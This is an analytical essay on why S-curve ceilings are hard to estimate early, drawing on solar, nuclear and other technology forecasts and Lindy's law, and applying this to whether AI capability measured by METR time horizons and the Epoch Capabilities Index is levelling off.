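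For most buyers, computation per dollar matters more than clock speed. Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX cost $599 in 2006 and could do about 346 billion standard (32-bit) calculations a second. The RTX 5090 cost $1,999 at its launch in 2025 and could do about 105 trillion. Calculations per dollar rose 91-fold in a little over 18 years, or 28% a year without adjusting for inflation, while clock speed barely changed.

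The most recent step, from Nvidia's RTX 4090 of 2022 to the RTX 5090 more than two years later, barely changed the number of 32-bit calculations per launch dollar. On Nvidia's preferred measure for AI work, calculations per dollar doubled, but Nvidia counted 8-bit calculations for the older card and 4-bit ones for the newer. Shorter numbers are quicker to process, and many AI systems tolerate the loss of precision, so some users gained a great deal, while scientists who need 32-bit precision gained almost nothing per dollar. Two cards are too few to establish a trend, and launch prices reflect what buyers will pay as well as what chips cost to make. Memory prices, for instance, rose steeply in late 2025 and early 2026 because demand from data centres exceeded supply, although the cost of DRAM had fallen by about a third a year for decades.

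## Whether a ceiling can be seen before it is reached

In its early years, a technology grows almost the same way whether its ceiling is five or fifty times the current level, or it has no ceiling. Forecasters can usually estimate the growth rate from this early data, but they have to estimate the ceiling mostly from other evidence.

### What a distant ceiling does to the data

Early on, the logistic curve L(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))) is nearly the same as the exponential

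E(t) = K × e^(r(t − t₀)).

Dividing the first by the second gives

L/E = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − t₀))) = 1 − L/K.

A logistic curve falls below the exponential that matches its early growth by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling it is 5% below the exponential, and at 20% it is 20% below.

Measurement error can easily hide a shortfall of that size. Suppose an analyst has ten yearly measurements of a technology's level, each with a typical random error of 20%. The true level is now 100, and the early growth rate r is 0.4, or about 49% a year. The table compares four possible ceilings with no ceiling.

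| Ceiling | Current shortfall from the early exponential | Largest gap from the best-fitting exponential | Level ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 13% | 196 |
| 500 | 20% | 5% | 466 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3% | 858 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 1% | 1,484 |
| none | 0% | 0% | 5,460 |

The gaps in the third column are small because the analyst has to estimate the early exponential from the same ten readings. An exponential with a slightly lower growth rate accounts for most of the shortfall. If the ceiling is 500, an exponential with a rate of 0.38 instead of 0.40 stays within about 5% of the true curve throughout, while the readings are typically off by 20%.

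Even a statistical test designed for this kind of bend would detect the ceiling of 500 only about 7% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate of 5%. It would detect the ceiling of 200, which the technology is already halfway to, about 22% of the time. To detect the ceiling of 500 four times out of five, the analyst would need readings accurate to about 3%. A longer record helps less than one might expect, because the extra years come from the beginning, when the ceiling had even less effect. Even an analyst who knew the early exponential perfectly would detect the ceiling of 500 only about a third of the time. Yet the highest and lowest levels in the last column differ by a factor of 28.

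In logistic growth, the amount added per year is rL − (r/K)L², where L is the current level, K is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate. The first term drives growth and the second damps it, but the damping term is tiny when L is small compared with K. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) concludes that data from the growth phase contain little information about the damping term, and that late data contain little about the growth term. Forecasts therefore tend to be poor unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it.

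### Ceilings estimated from part of a curve

Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, gives a rule of thumb based on some 35,000 fits to simulated data that he carried out with Alain Debecker. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence (he later gave 95%). This is encouraging for forecasts made after the inflection point, but a forecaster has to know the ceiling already to know that the data cover half of the curve. The simulated data also followed a logistic curve, which real data may not.

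In April 2020, Crozier published a simpler simulation in *Forecasting s-curves is hard*. She chose one S-curve at random, added random errors to points on it, and refitted an S-curve by least squares as more points became available. The fits were very bad during the exponential phase. They were still wrong after more than 40 points, when growth had become roughly linear, and matched the original curve only once the points began to level off. This is a single example, but the conditions favored accurate forecasts, because she fitted the same type of curve that had produced the data.

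*Why is forecasting s-curves hard?* (2020), a blog post responding to Crozier, describes a stricter rule from modelling drug effects: the data should reach at least 95% of the maximum effect. Pharmacologists can sometimes meet this rule by testing a higher dose, but technology forecasters have no equivalent, and by the time their data reach 95% of the ceiling, little is left to forecast.

Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. In his thesis, Wagenvoort simulated 10,000 noisy logistic records for each of many stages of growth and fitted a curve to each record. The records had 50 yearly points, with errors of about 10% in the early years. When the last point was at 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 40% of the true value. The simulated technology was going to grow 20-fold, but the typical fit predicted eightfold growth. Half of the estimates fell between 20% and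 55% of the true ceiling. The bias lasted until the data covered 30 to 40% of the curve.

That result came from a fitting method that matched the noise in the data. Another standard method, which minimises squared errors in the original units, had a median estimate of 70% of the true ceiling but was far less reliable, with the middle half of its estimates ranging from 0.2 to 20 times the true value.

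The fitted growth rate was about right at every stage, so the forecasts looked good at first. At 5% of the ceiling, the true inflection point was ten years away, but in the median fit it was seven years away. A typical forecast followed the true curve for around five years, up to about 20% of the ceiling, and then fell increasingly behind. Wagenvoort suggests that this bias may partly explain Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

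The size of the bias depends on the assumptions. With Gompertz curves, for example, it was confined to the first 20% of the curve. But practical experience also suggests that the bias exists. After fitting 15,000 to 20,000 logistic curves, Modis wrote in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that all fitting programs are generally biased towards a low ceiling. His remedy is to fit the data several times, weighting the points differently each time, and keep the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years. Modis replied to his critics that this was within the expected error, which is correct by his own rule. But his method is difficult for anyone else to check because it relies on judgement to choose between fits.

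### Correcting the bias

Wagenvoort corrects a ceiling estimate by measuring the error of the same fitting method on artificial data whose ceiling he knows. He fits the real data, then uses the estimated growth rate and noise to generate many artificial records. He cuts these off at different stages, fits them the same way, and finds the stage at which their fits place the inflection point as far ahead as the real fit does. If the fits at that stage estimate the ceiling at 40% of its true value on average, he divides the real estimate by 0.4.

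In simulations, the correction removed nearly all of the median bias. When the technology had reached 5% of its ceiling, half of the corrected estimates fell between about 60% and 125% of the true value. But the method works only if the technology follows the assumed curve and the forecaster knows what kind of noise the data contain. It also worked less well when Wagenvoort raised the noise from 0.1 to 0.2.

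The estimated noise is 0.52 in the solar record and about 0.4 in the electric vehicle record, which has only 15 yearly figures. The corrected fit projects that world solar capacity will grow 30% a year, from 1,852 gigawatts (GW) in 2024 to about 9,000 GW in 2030, and that electric vehicles will rise from around 20% of new car sales to about 70% in 2030. Wagenvoort presents these projections as illustrations of the method. They are a good reason to suspect that standard fits are too low, but the data are too noisy to establish by how much.

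### Forecasts that missed in both directions

*Beyond 2050* (2025) notes that the IEA's scenarios consistently underestimated the growth of solar capacity. In the central scenario of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* for 2012, capacity rose from 67 GW in 2011 to just over 600 GW in 2035. That is an average of 22 GW a year, less than the roughly 30 GW that the world had installed in 2011. By 2024, actual capacity was already three times the scenario's figure for 2035. According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, each new outlook projected that annual additions would level off or even fall, but solar kept growing at its old rate.

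In the IEA's defence, the 2012 scenario included only policies that governments had already adopted or announced. The IEA also models the whole energy system instead of fitting S-curves, so its errors don't confirm Wagenvoort's result. He does suggest, though, that the bias partly explains low renewable forecasts in general. The IEA's record is better evidence of a broader habit of treating the latest year's additions as roughly normal even though they have been growing for decades. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* finds the same habit in UN projections of birth rates, which repeatedly showed a steady decline slowing down immediately.

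Forecasts for nuclear power, unlike those for solar power, were far too high. In the early 1970s, when reactors were spreading quickly, the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have at least 3,600 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000. The world had about 350 GW that year, roughly a tenth of the forecast, and it still has less than 400 GW. Growth in electricity demand had slowed, reactors had become more expensive and public opposition had grown. None of these is a physical limit, and nobody could have foreseen them by fitting a curve to the data of 1973. The errors in solar forecasts therefore don't show that forecasters should never predict a slowdown.

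### Slowdowns that aren't the approach to a ceiling

Growth in wind and solar power has slowed in many countries without levelling off. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) found in national records that growth is erratic at first, then takes off and accelerates briefly, until the technology supplies only about 3% of a country's electricity. After that, its share grows by about 0.7 percentage points a year on average, with faster and slower periods that the researchers call pulses.

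At that pace, going from 3% to 30% of electricity takes nearly 40 years. But countries differ greatly. For solar, the middle half of countries gained between 0.3 and 1.9 percentage points a year, so the same increase could take 14 to 90 years.

The team's companion article, *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (2026), reports that a logistic curve fitted to such a record can put the ceiling too high or too low. A fit to the accelerating phase may put it too high because acceleration ends sooner than the curve predicts. A fit made just after the first peak may put it too low because it treats that peak as the midpoint of the whole curve and excludes later pulses. The article gives examples from Greece, the Netherlands, Australia and China in which growth after the first pulse was faster than before.

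This seems to conflict with Wagenvoort's finding that early fits are too low. But his simulated technologies kept accelerating until they reached half of their ceiling (about 37% in the Gompertz simulations), whereas wind and solar in many countries stopped accelerating far earlier. Whether an early fit is too high or too low depends on the later growth that the forecaster is trying to predict.

In *Beyond S-Curves* (2026), an earlier version of the study, Jakhmola and colleagues argue that the pattern arises because renewables depend heavily on government policy. For example, a new subsidy can start a pulse, and a change in land-use rules can end it. If they are right, the pattern may not apply to products that people buy without government support.

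In backtests, the team's measures did better than year-on-year trends or the parameters of fitted S-curves. The companion article also describes a forecasting model trained on 13,000 simulated worlds, each with 150 countries, to relate early national growth to later global growth. Using data up to 2015, the model projected that onshore wind would supply 7.8% of the world's electricity in 2023, with a middle range of 7.1 to 8.8%. The actual share was 7%. In backtests for five technologies, including nuclear power and mobile phones, the model outperformed both logistic and exponential fits.

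Jakhmola and colleagues also conclude that peak growth in the leading countries is a reliable upper bound for growth in the world as a whole. This is partly arithmetic, because the world's gain in percentage points is roughly a weighted average of national gains and so can't exceed the fastest country's gain in the same year. But this limits future growth only if countries that start later don't grow faster than the pioneers did. The Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?* reports that developing countries, which introduced wind and solar later, did not. That could change, since solar panels now cost a fraction of what the pioneers paid. The bound also applies only to the speed of growth, so a country or the world could stay below it every year and still end up at almost any level.

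The two approaches lead to very different forecasts for renewables. With Wagenvoort's corrected fit for solar, the world slightly exceeds its pledge to triple renewable capacity by 2030. In Jakhmola and colleagues' model, the pledge is near the 95th percentile, so the world will very probably miss it. Their central estimate is that solar will supply 21% of the world's electricity in 2050. Even if electricity generation doubled by then, that share would be about 13 PWh. This is roughly the lower end of the 90% interval in Wagenvoort's thesis, and the lower end in the Oxford team's later paper is 18 PWh.

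Both groups know how much solar power the world has, so their forecasts differ because they make different assumptions about what follows early growth. The next few years should help settle which is right. Jakhmola and colleagues expect solar to reach 12.3% of electricity in 2030, about twice its share in 2024. At its recent growth rate of about 30% a year, solar output would double in less than three years.

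Tankwa argues that the main problem usually lies in how people interpret S-curves, and names six recurring sources of error: level, stage, object, purpose, interpretation and horizon. All six seem to play a part in the arguments about solar power:

- **Level:** world solar power is still accelerating, but many individual countries have passed a peak.
- **Stage:** a technology in its formative phase is especially likely to tempt forecasters into overconfident fits.
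- **Object:** capacity, annual additions and share of electricity can each give a different impression.
- **Purpose:** a logistic curve can summarise a finished history well and still be a poor forecasting tool.
- **Interpretation:** a good fit doesn't show that some mechanism forces growth to follow the curve.
- **Horizon:** a fit may be accurate enough for the next five years and useless for the next thirty.

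Tankwa regards S-curves as empirical regularities, while Modis calls logistic growth a natural law that holds as long as the future brings only the kinds of events that occurred during the years covered by the data. Competitors will launch new products, for example, but they also did so in those years, so the fitted curve already reflects it. It is useful to ask whether any forecast meets this condition. But the condition also makes the law too easy to defend, because after a failed forecast one can nearly always find something that hadn't happened before. The national wind and solar records fit Tankwa's view better.

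### How long an unexplained trend lasts

When neither the data nor an understanding of the process reveals a ceiling, forecasters still need a default assumption. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander proposes using Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

The argument assumes that today is a random moment in the trend's life, so the fraction of that life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the trend is t years old, it will last at least another s years only if that fraction is at most t/(t + s). The probability of this is

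P = t / (t + s).

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. Under the rule, the trend then has a 78% chance (7/9) of lasting at least two more years, a 50% chance of lasting another seven, and a 33% chance of lasting another 14. Alexander uses the rule mainly against people who are sure that AI progress will level off soon, but it counts equally against anyone who is sure that progress will continue for decades.

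The result depends on the start date, which Alexander admits is somewhat arbitrary. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 18% if it began in 2017, the year he gives for the early language model GPT-1, and 13% if it began in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest. Alexander also writes that one should count from the last time the trend changed shape, so an analyst who thinks AI progress last changed speed two years ago would get 50%.

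"About as long again" is also ambiguous. Alexander first describes the law as a statement about the average, but under this formula the median remaining life is seven years and the average is infinite. The average is approximately the sum of the chances of surviving at least one more year, two more years, three more years and so on (7/8 + 7/9 + 7/10 + ...), which grows without limit. For the average to be seven years, extremely long lives would have to be less likely, as they are under P = (t / (t + s))². That formula gives a median of just under three years. Both formulas are reasonable readings of the rule, but the chance that the trend ends within two years is 22% under the first and 40% under the second.

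The assumption of a random moment is doubtful too. People tend to ask how long a trend will last once it has become conspicuous, and perhaps also when they first see signs of trouble. If such moments come late in a trend's life, the formula overestimates how long the trend will last. The formula also makes sense only if the risk of ending is unknown. Age matters in Lindy's law because a long life is evidence that this risk is low. If every trend had a known 2% risk of ending each year, age would not matter, and any trend would have about a 4% chance of ending within two years.

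Forecasters should let whatever else they know override the formula. GreenBiz calculated that wind and solar would reach 45% of the world's electricity in 2030 if their share kept growing by 15% a year, as it did from 2015 to 2020. At that rate, the share would pass 100% in about 2036. (GreenBiz gives 2033, which doesn't match its own growth rate.) The formula gives a trend that was five years old in 2020 a 24% chance of lasting until 2036, even though a share can't exceed 100%.

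Evidence about a rival technology can matter just as much. By 2000, American mail volume had been rising for about a century, so the formula gave only a 6% chance that it would peak within six years. It peaked in 2006. An outcome with a 6% chance does not refute the formula, but the spread of email was already a good reason to estimate a higher chance.

Alexander agrees that understanding a process is better than relying on its age. Forecasters can predict an epidemic, for instance, from how fast the disease spreads, how quickly people recover and how many are still susceptible. He thinks AI is only partly understood. Forecasters know something about the cost of data centres and how quickly companies can build them, but not how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of data. Partial knowledge can still rule out some outcomes. If a seven-year-old trend depended on an input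 that was certain to run out in five years, the formula's 58% chance of the trend lasting longer than that would drop to zero.

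## Whether measured AI capability is levelling off

AI developers usually report progress as percentage scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Such scores have to level off, because no model can get more than 100% right. To tell whether AI capability itself is levelling off, researchers need a measure without a maximum. Two such measures are in wide use, and neither shows a plateau so far, though one has become unreliable for the newest models.

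### Scores that can't pass 100%

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with doctorates in the relevant field get about a third of them wrong. When the benchmark came out in November 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 39% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 50% in March 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 77% that September, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 92% in November 2025. The best score rose by 38 points in the first ten months and by 15 in the next fourteen. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 94% in February 2026, 6 points below the maximum.

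Scores slow down like this even if the models improve at a perfectly steady rate. Test designers commonly assume that the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between ability and difficulty:

score = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose a model starts 4 units below a benchmark's difficulty and gains 2 units every year. Over four years, its score goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The score follows an S-curve even though ability rises in a straight line. Low scores can also be misleading, because a model that scores zero may still be getting better at easier versions of the same problems.

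### METR's time horizon and the Epoch index

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits the curve

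P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This logistic curve describes success at different task lengths and has nothing to do with growth over time.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. They need little knowledge of a particular project, so a two-hour horizon is closer to what a new contractor can do in two hours than to what an experienced employee can.

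METR's original paper, from March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the horizon has grown about tenfold a year since 2024, doubling about every three and a half months.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many models' scores on dozens of benchmarks. It uses the formula above with an extra parameter for how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, Epoch can place a model that took only easy tests and one that took only hard ones on a single scale. When the best models score close to the maximum on one benchmark, harder benchmarks can still be used to tell them apart.

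The best score on the index has risen in roughly a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year, and Epoch's table shows no slowdown up to June 2026. The record rose from 136.6 (OpenAI's o1-mini) to 150 (GPT-5) in eleven months, and then to 162.5 (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5) in ten more, a rate of about 15 points a year in both periods. About six points of that rise came after the release of Gemini 3.1 Pro, when scores on GPQA Diamond had almost no room left to improve.

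### Why neither shape is more real

METR's horizon has risen exponentially and the index in a straight line, but they reflect much the same progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success. If the index rises 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to what METR has measured.

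The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* shows that the same thing happens within METR's data. The share of METR's tasks that the best models complete has risen in fairly straight lines, and the horizon has doubled about once for each extra 6% of tasks. According to the essay, this is because the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, so a steady gain in the difficulty a model can handle appears as exponential growth in hours.

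Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If minutes measure capability, that one update added more than all earlier AI progress combined. On Epoch's index, it added 5 points, or about four months of normal progress. The index's figure is more plausible, but its points aren't natural units either. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention. More importantly, the spacing of all the other models depends on the choice of the curve σ, and other curves would fit the scores about as well.

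Equal multiples of the time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so the horizon probably overstates their progress in those years relative to later ones.

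Whether progress is speeding up or slowing down thus depends partly on the scale, but whether it has stopped does not. If new models were no better than old ones, both charts would be flat, as would any other chart that ranks the models in the same order. The exponential shape of METR's chart isn't evidence against a coming plateau, nor is the straight line on Epoch's evidence for one.

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

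*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the most detailed case for levelling off. It uses the 15 models in METR's data that were the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fits a logistic curve to their time horizons by minimising the squared errors in minutes. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published. METR had also considered a logistic curve, but had put the inflection point far in the future.

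They also built a model with two parts, because they think that two different technologies produced the growth:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability comes from larger models and more data. Reasoning ability comes from training models to work through a problem step by step before they answer, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. Each ability follows its own curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. When both curves were sigmoids, the inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning ability. In this account, reasoning arrived just as growth in base ability was starting to slow, and the combination looked like unbroken exponential growth.

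| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 |
| Two parts, both sigmoids | 203.69 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 |
| Two parts, both splines (flexible curves) | 511.80 | 23 |
| Two parts, both exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 |

The single sigmoid's lead over METR's exponential is less impressive than it looks. Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. The sigmoid also has three parameters, one more than the exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that such differences make the comparison unfair, and that they scored every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

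The two-part exponential model in the last row can reproduce METR's curve almost exactly if γ₂ is close to zero, so it should be able to fit about as well. Its error was eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success on individual tasks and then measured their error in minutes. The bottom of the table is therefore weak evidence against exponential growth.

### What the theorem adds

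Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about what happens when several technologies, each with its own ceiling, multiply one another's effects. Take k sigmoids whose inflection points are evenly spaced, α apart (with α at least 2), and multiply them:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × ... × σ(x − kα)

Well before its inflection point, each sigmoid grows at a rate of 1. Growth rates add up when quantities multiply, so the product of five sigmoids at first grows at a rate of 5. After the first inflection point the rate drops to about 4, after the second to about 3, and so on. Once the last one has passed, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling and can grow at most fourfold. Between the first and last inflection points, it is roughly

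f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

which still rises quickly but bends downwards on a logarithmic scale.

The plateau follows from the assumption that the number of technologies is fixed, since the product of five quantities that each have a ceiling also has a ceiling. If researchers keep adding technologies, growth can continue, as it can with the successive S-curves of other technologies. Ge and colleagues say that progress in their model ends only if breakthroughs end, and they leave it to others to judge how likely that is.

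The theorem also fits METR's record poorly. Under the theorem, the growth rate falls from the first inflection point onwards, but the horizon has grown faster since 2024 than before. A technology that starts late can raise the growth rate, as reasoning does in the two-part model, but the theorem assumes that every component is growing from the beginning. The forecast that a plateau will come soon therefore depends on the fitted dates, and the fitted date for reasoning is more than six months after the last model in the data.

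Ge and colleagues say that continued exponential growth is plausible and that they aren't offering a rigorous forecast. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract keeps that caveat. Their narrower claim that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile is easier to defend than the title.

### Testing the fitted ceiling

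Fitting the sigmoid to horizons in minutes gives the newest models nearly all the weight. A 20% miss is an error of 27 minutes for GPT-5's horizon but one minute for a five-minute horizon, and after squaring, the first error counts about 750 times as much. This would be reasonable if METR measured every horizon to within the same number of minutes, but its uncertainty is closer to a percentage of the horizon, and that percentage is large for the best models. The sigmoid therefore mostly describes the last few models, whose horizons are the least certain in minutes.

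A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, which here is 6 June 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports horizons of 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, from July. A straight line between them gives 103 minutes on 6 June, which implies a ceiling of 206 minutes, or just under three and a half hours. An error of 5 minutes in the value at the inflection point would change the ceiling by only 10 minutes.

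METR changed its task suite in January 2026, so later time horizons aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. The new suite raised GPT-5's estimated horizon from 137 minutes to 214 (METR, 2026). Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same proportion gives about 320 minutes. METR later corrected an error that had made recent horizons up to 20% too long, so this ceiling is probably too high, which favours the sigmoid.

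| Model | Added to METR's tracker | 50% horizon | Relative to a ceiling of 206 minutes | Relative to a ceiling of 320 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.9 hours | 1.4 times | 0.9 times |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 5.9 hours | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | at least 4.7 times | at least 3 times |

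Opus 4.6 came out four days before the date on the preprint. So within months a model had passed the implied ceiling by a wide margin, even after the adjustment. Earlier, on the old suite, METR's first figure for Opus 4.5, published in December 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, about 40% above the ceiling. But its 95% interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20, so that figure alone couldn't have shown that the ceiling was too low. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the Pennsylvania fit first among its misidentified sigmoids, which is a fair description of the single sigmoid.

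The old exponential's forecast was also too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 137 minutes gives just over four hours in February 2026, a third of Opus 4.6's horizon. Ge and colleagues' two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so it has the same error. The horizons of early 2026 are evidence against a plateau at three or five hours, but they can't show whether there is one at a hundred hours.

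METR rejects logistic fits because, with data from only the lower part of any S-curve, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

### Where METR's measure runs out

The horizon has no maximum in principle, but METR can measure it only with the tasks it has. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite it used for Mythos Preview. If a model completes nearly everything, the point at which its success rate falls to 50% depends on a handful of the longest tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January 2026 suite and relied on estimates for the rest. In June 2026, it published three readings for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol instead of one figure, and did not consider them robust.

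A task suite that is too easy can create a false plateau, much as a percentage benchmark does. It can also create a false jump if a model happens to succeed at two or three more of the longest tasks. The increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may partly be a false jump. A chart of horizons from 2026 can't show whether growth continued at the same rate after Mythos Preview.

METR updated its time horizon plot in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,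 its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results show that judgement is behind, but a single round of tests can't show whether it has levelled off. Coding and mathematics are the easiest subjects to train for, because a computer can check the answers. Measures made up mostly of checkable tasks could therefore miss either a plateau or rapid progress in judgement.

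### Success at real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Neither rate shows any sign of a plateau.

Naam nevertheless argues that progress on real work is far slower than the benchmarks imply. He estimates that the 80% horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, is about 9 minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from Epoch's index to METR's scale give horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June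 to October than those extrapolations imply.

OpenAI's success rates and Naam's slow growth are compatible. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over 2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These figures are rough because they rest on only two groups of tasks, and the 80% ones lie well outside the data. Agents became much more likely to complete a long task, but hardly more reliable on short ones. Progress can therefore look exponential or nearly flat, depending on how reliable a forecaster needs the work to be.

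The mix of tasks may also have changed. People hand over harder work as agents improve, which keeps the success rate down. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are tidier than real work.

### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight growth curves on four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, forecast the following months, then added a data point and repeated. On the first three measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

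Six of the eight curves can't represent a slowdown, so the study mainly tested steady progress against acceleration. The pair of lines could have shown a slowdown, but it showed acceleration.

The essay on y-axes offers another explanation for the change in 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and they separate models more sharply than the older ones. METR's suite has a similar transition between its very short tasks and its longer ones. If the newer tests respond more strongly to the same gain in ability, steady progress will look like acceleration on both measures. The essay calls its evidence far from conclusive, but this possibility is a good reason not to count the horizon and the index as independent confirmations of acceleration.

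The claim of a second acceleration, since late 2025, comes mainly from one company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI's help with research.

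Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The estimate also includes unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos on an otherwise unchanged trend, but he thinks the internal models rule that out.

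Epoch's public table allows a partial check. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between June 2024 and September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. About half of the extra gain came from catching up with OpenAI, which Anthropic trailed by 3 points in September 2025 and slightly led by June 2026. The frontier as a whole, measured from GPT-5, continued on its earlier trend.

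### What would count against each view

Ge and colleagues most clearly represent the view that AI capability is levelling off, though they present it as a plausible alternative. Naam criticizes the benchmarks and argues that real-world progress is slow, but he does not argue that it is ending. Models have already exceeded the ceiling implied by Ge and colleagues' single sigmoid. Their two-part model would be wrong if horizons on a fixed suite kept doubling every few months well after July 2026. METR's November update points toward continued doubling on checkable tasks. Anyone who now expects a plateau should state its level and date in advance, because a forecast can't be tested if its ceiling is raised after each new model.

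METR's tracker and Epoch's index support the view that the established trend is continuing. METR says it has seen no evidence that growth in the time horizon is slowing, and Epoch describes its index as linear since September 2024. If the best score on the index rose by 7 points or less in a year, that would count against this view, and so would a rise of 25 points. A few disappointing months would be too little evidence, because the 90% interval for a leading model extends about 3 points either way.

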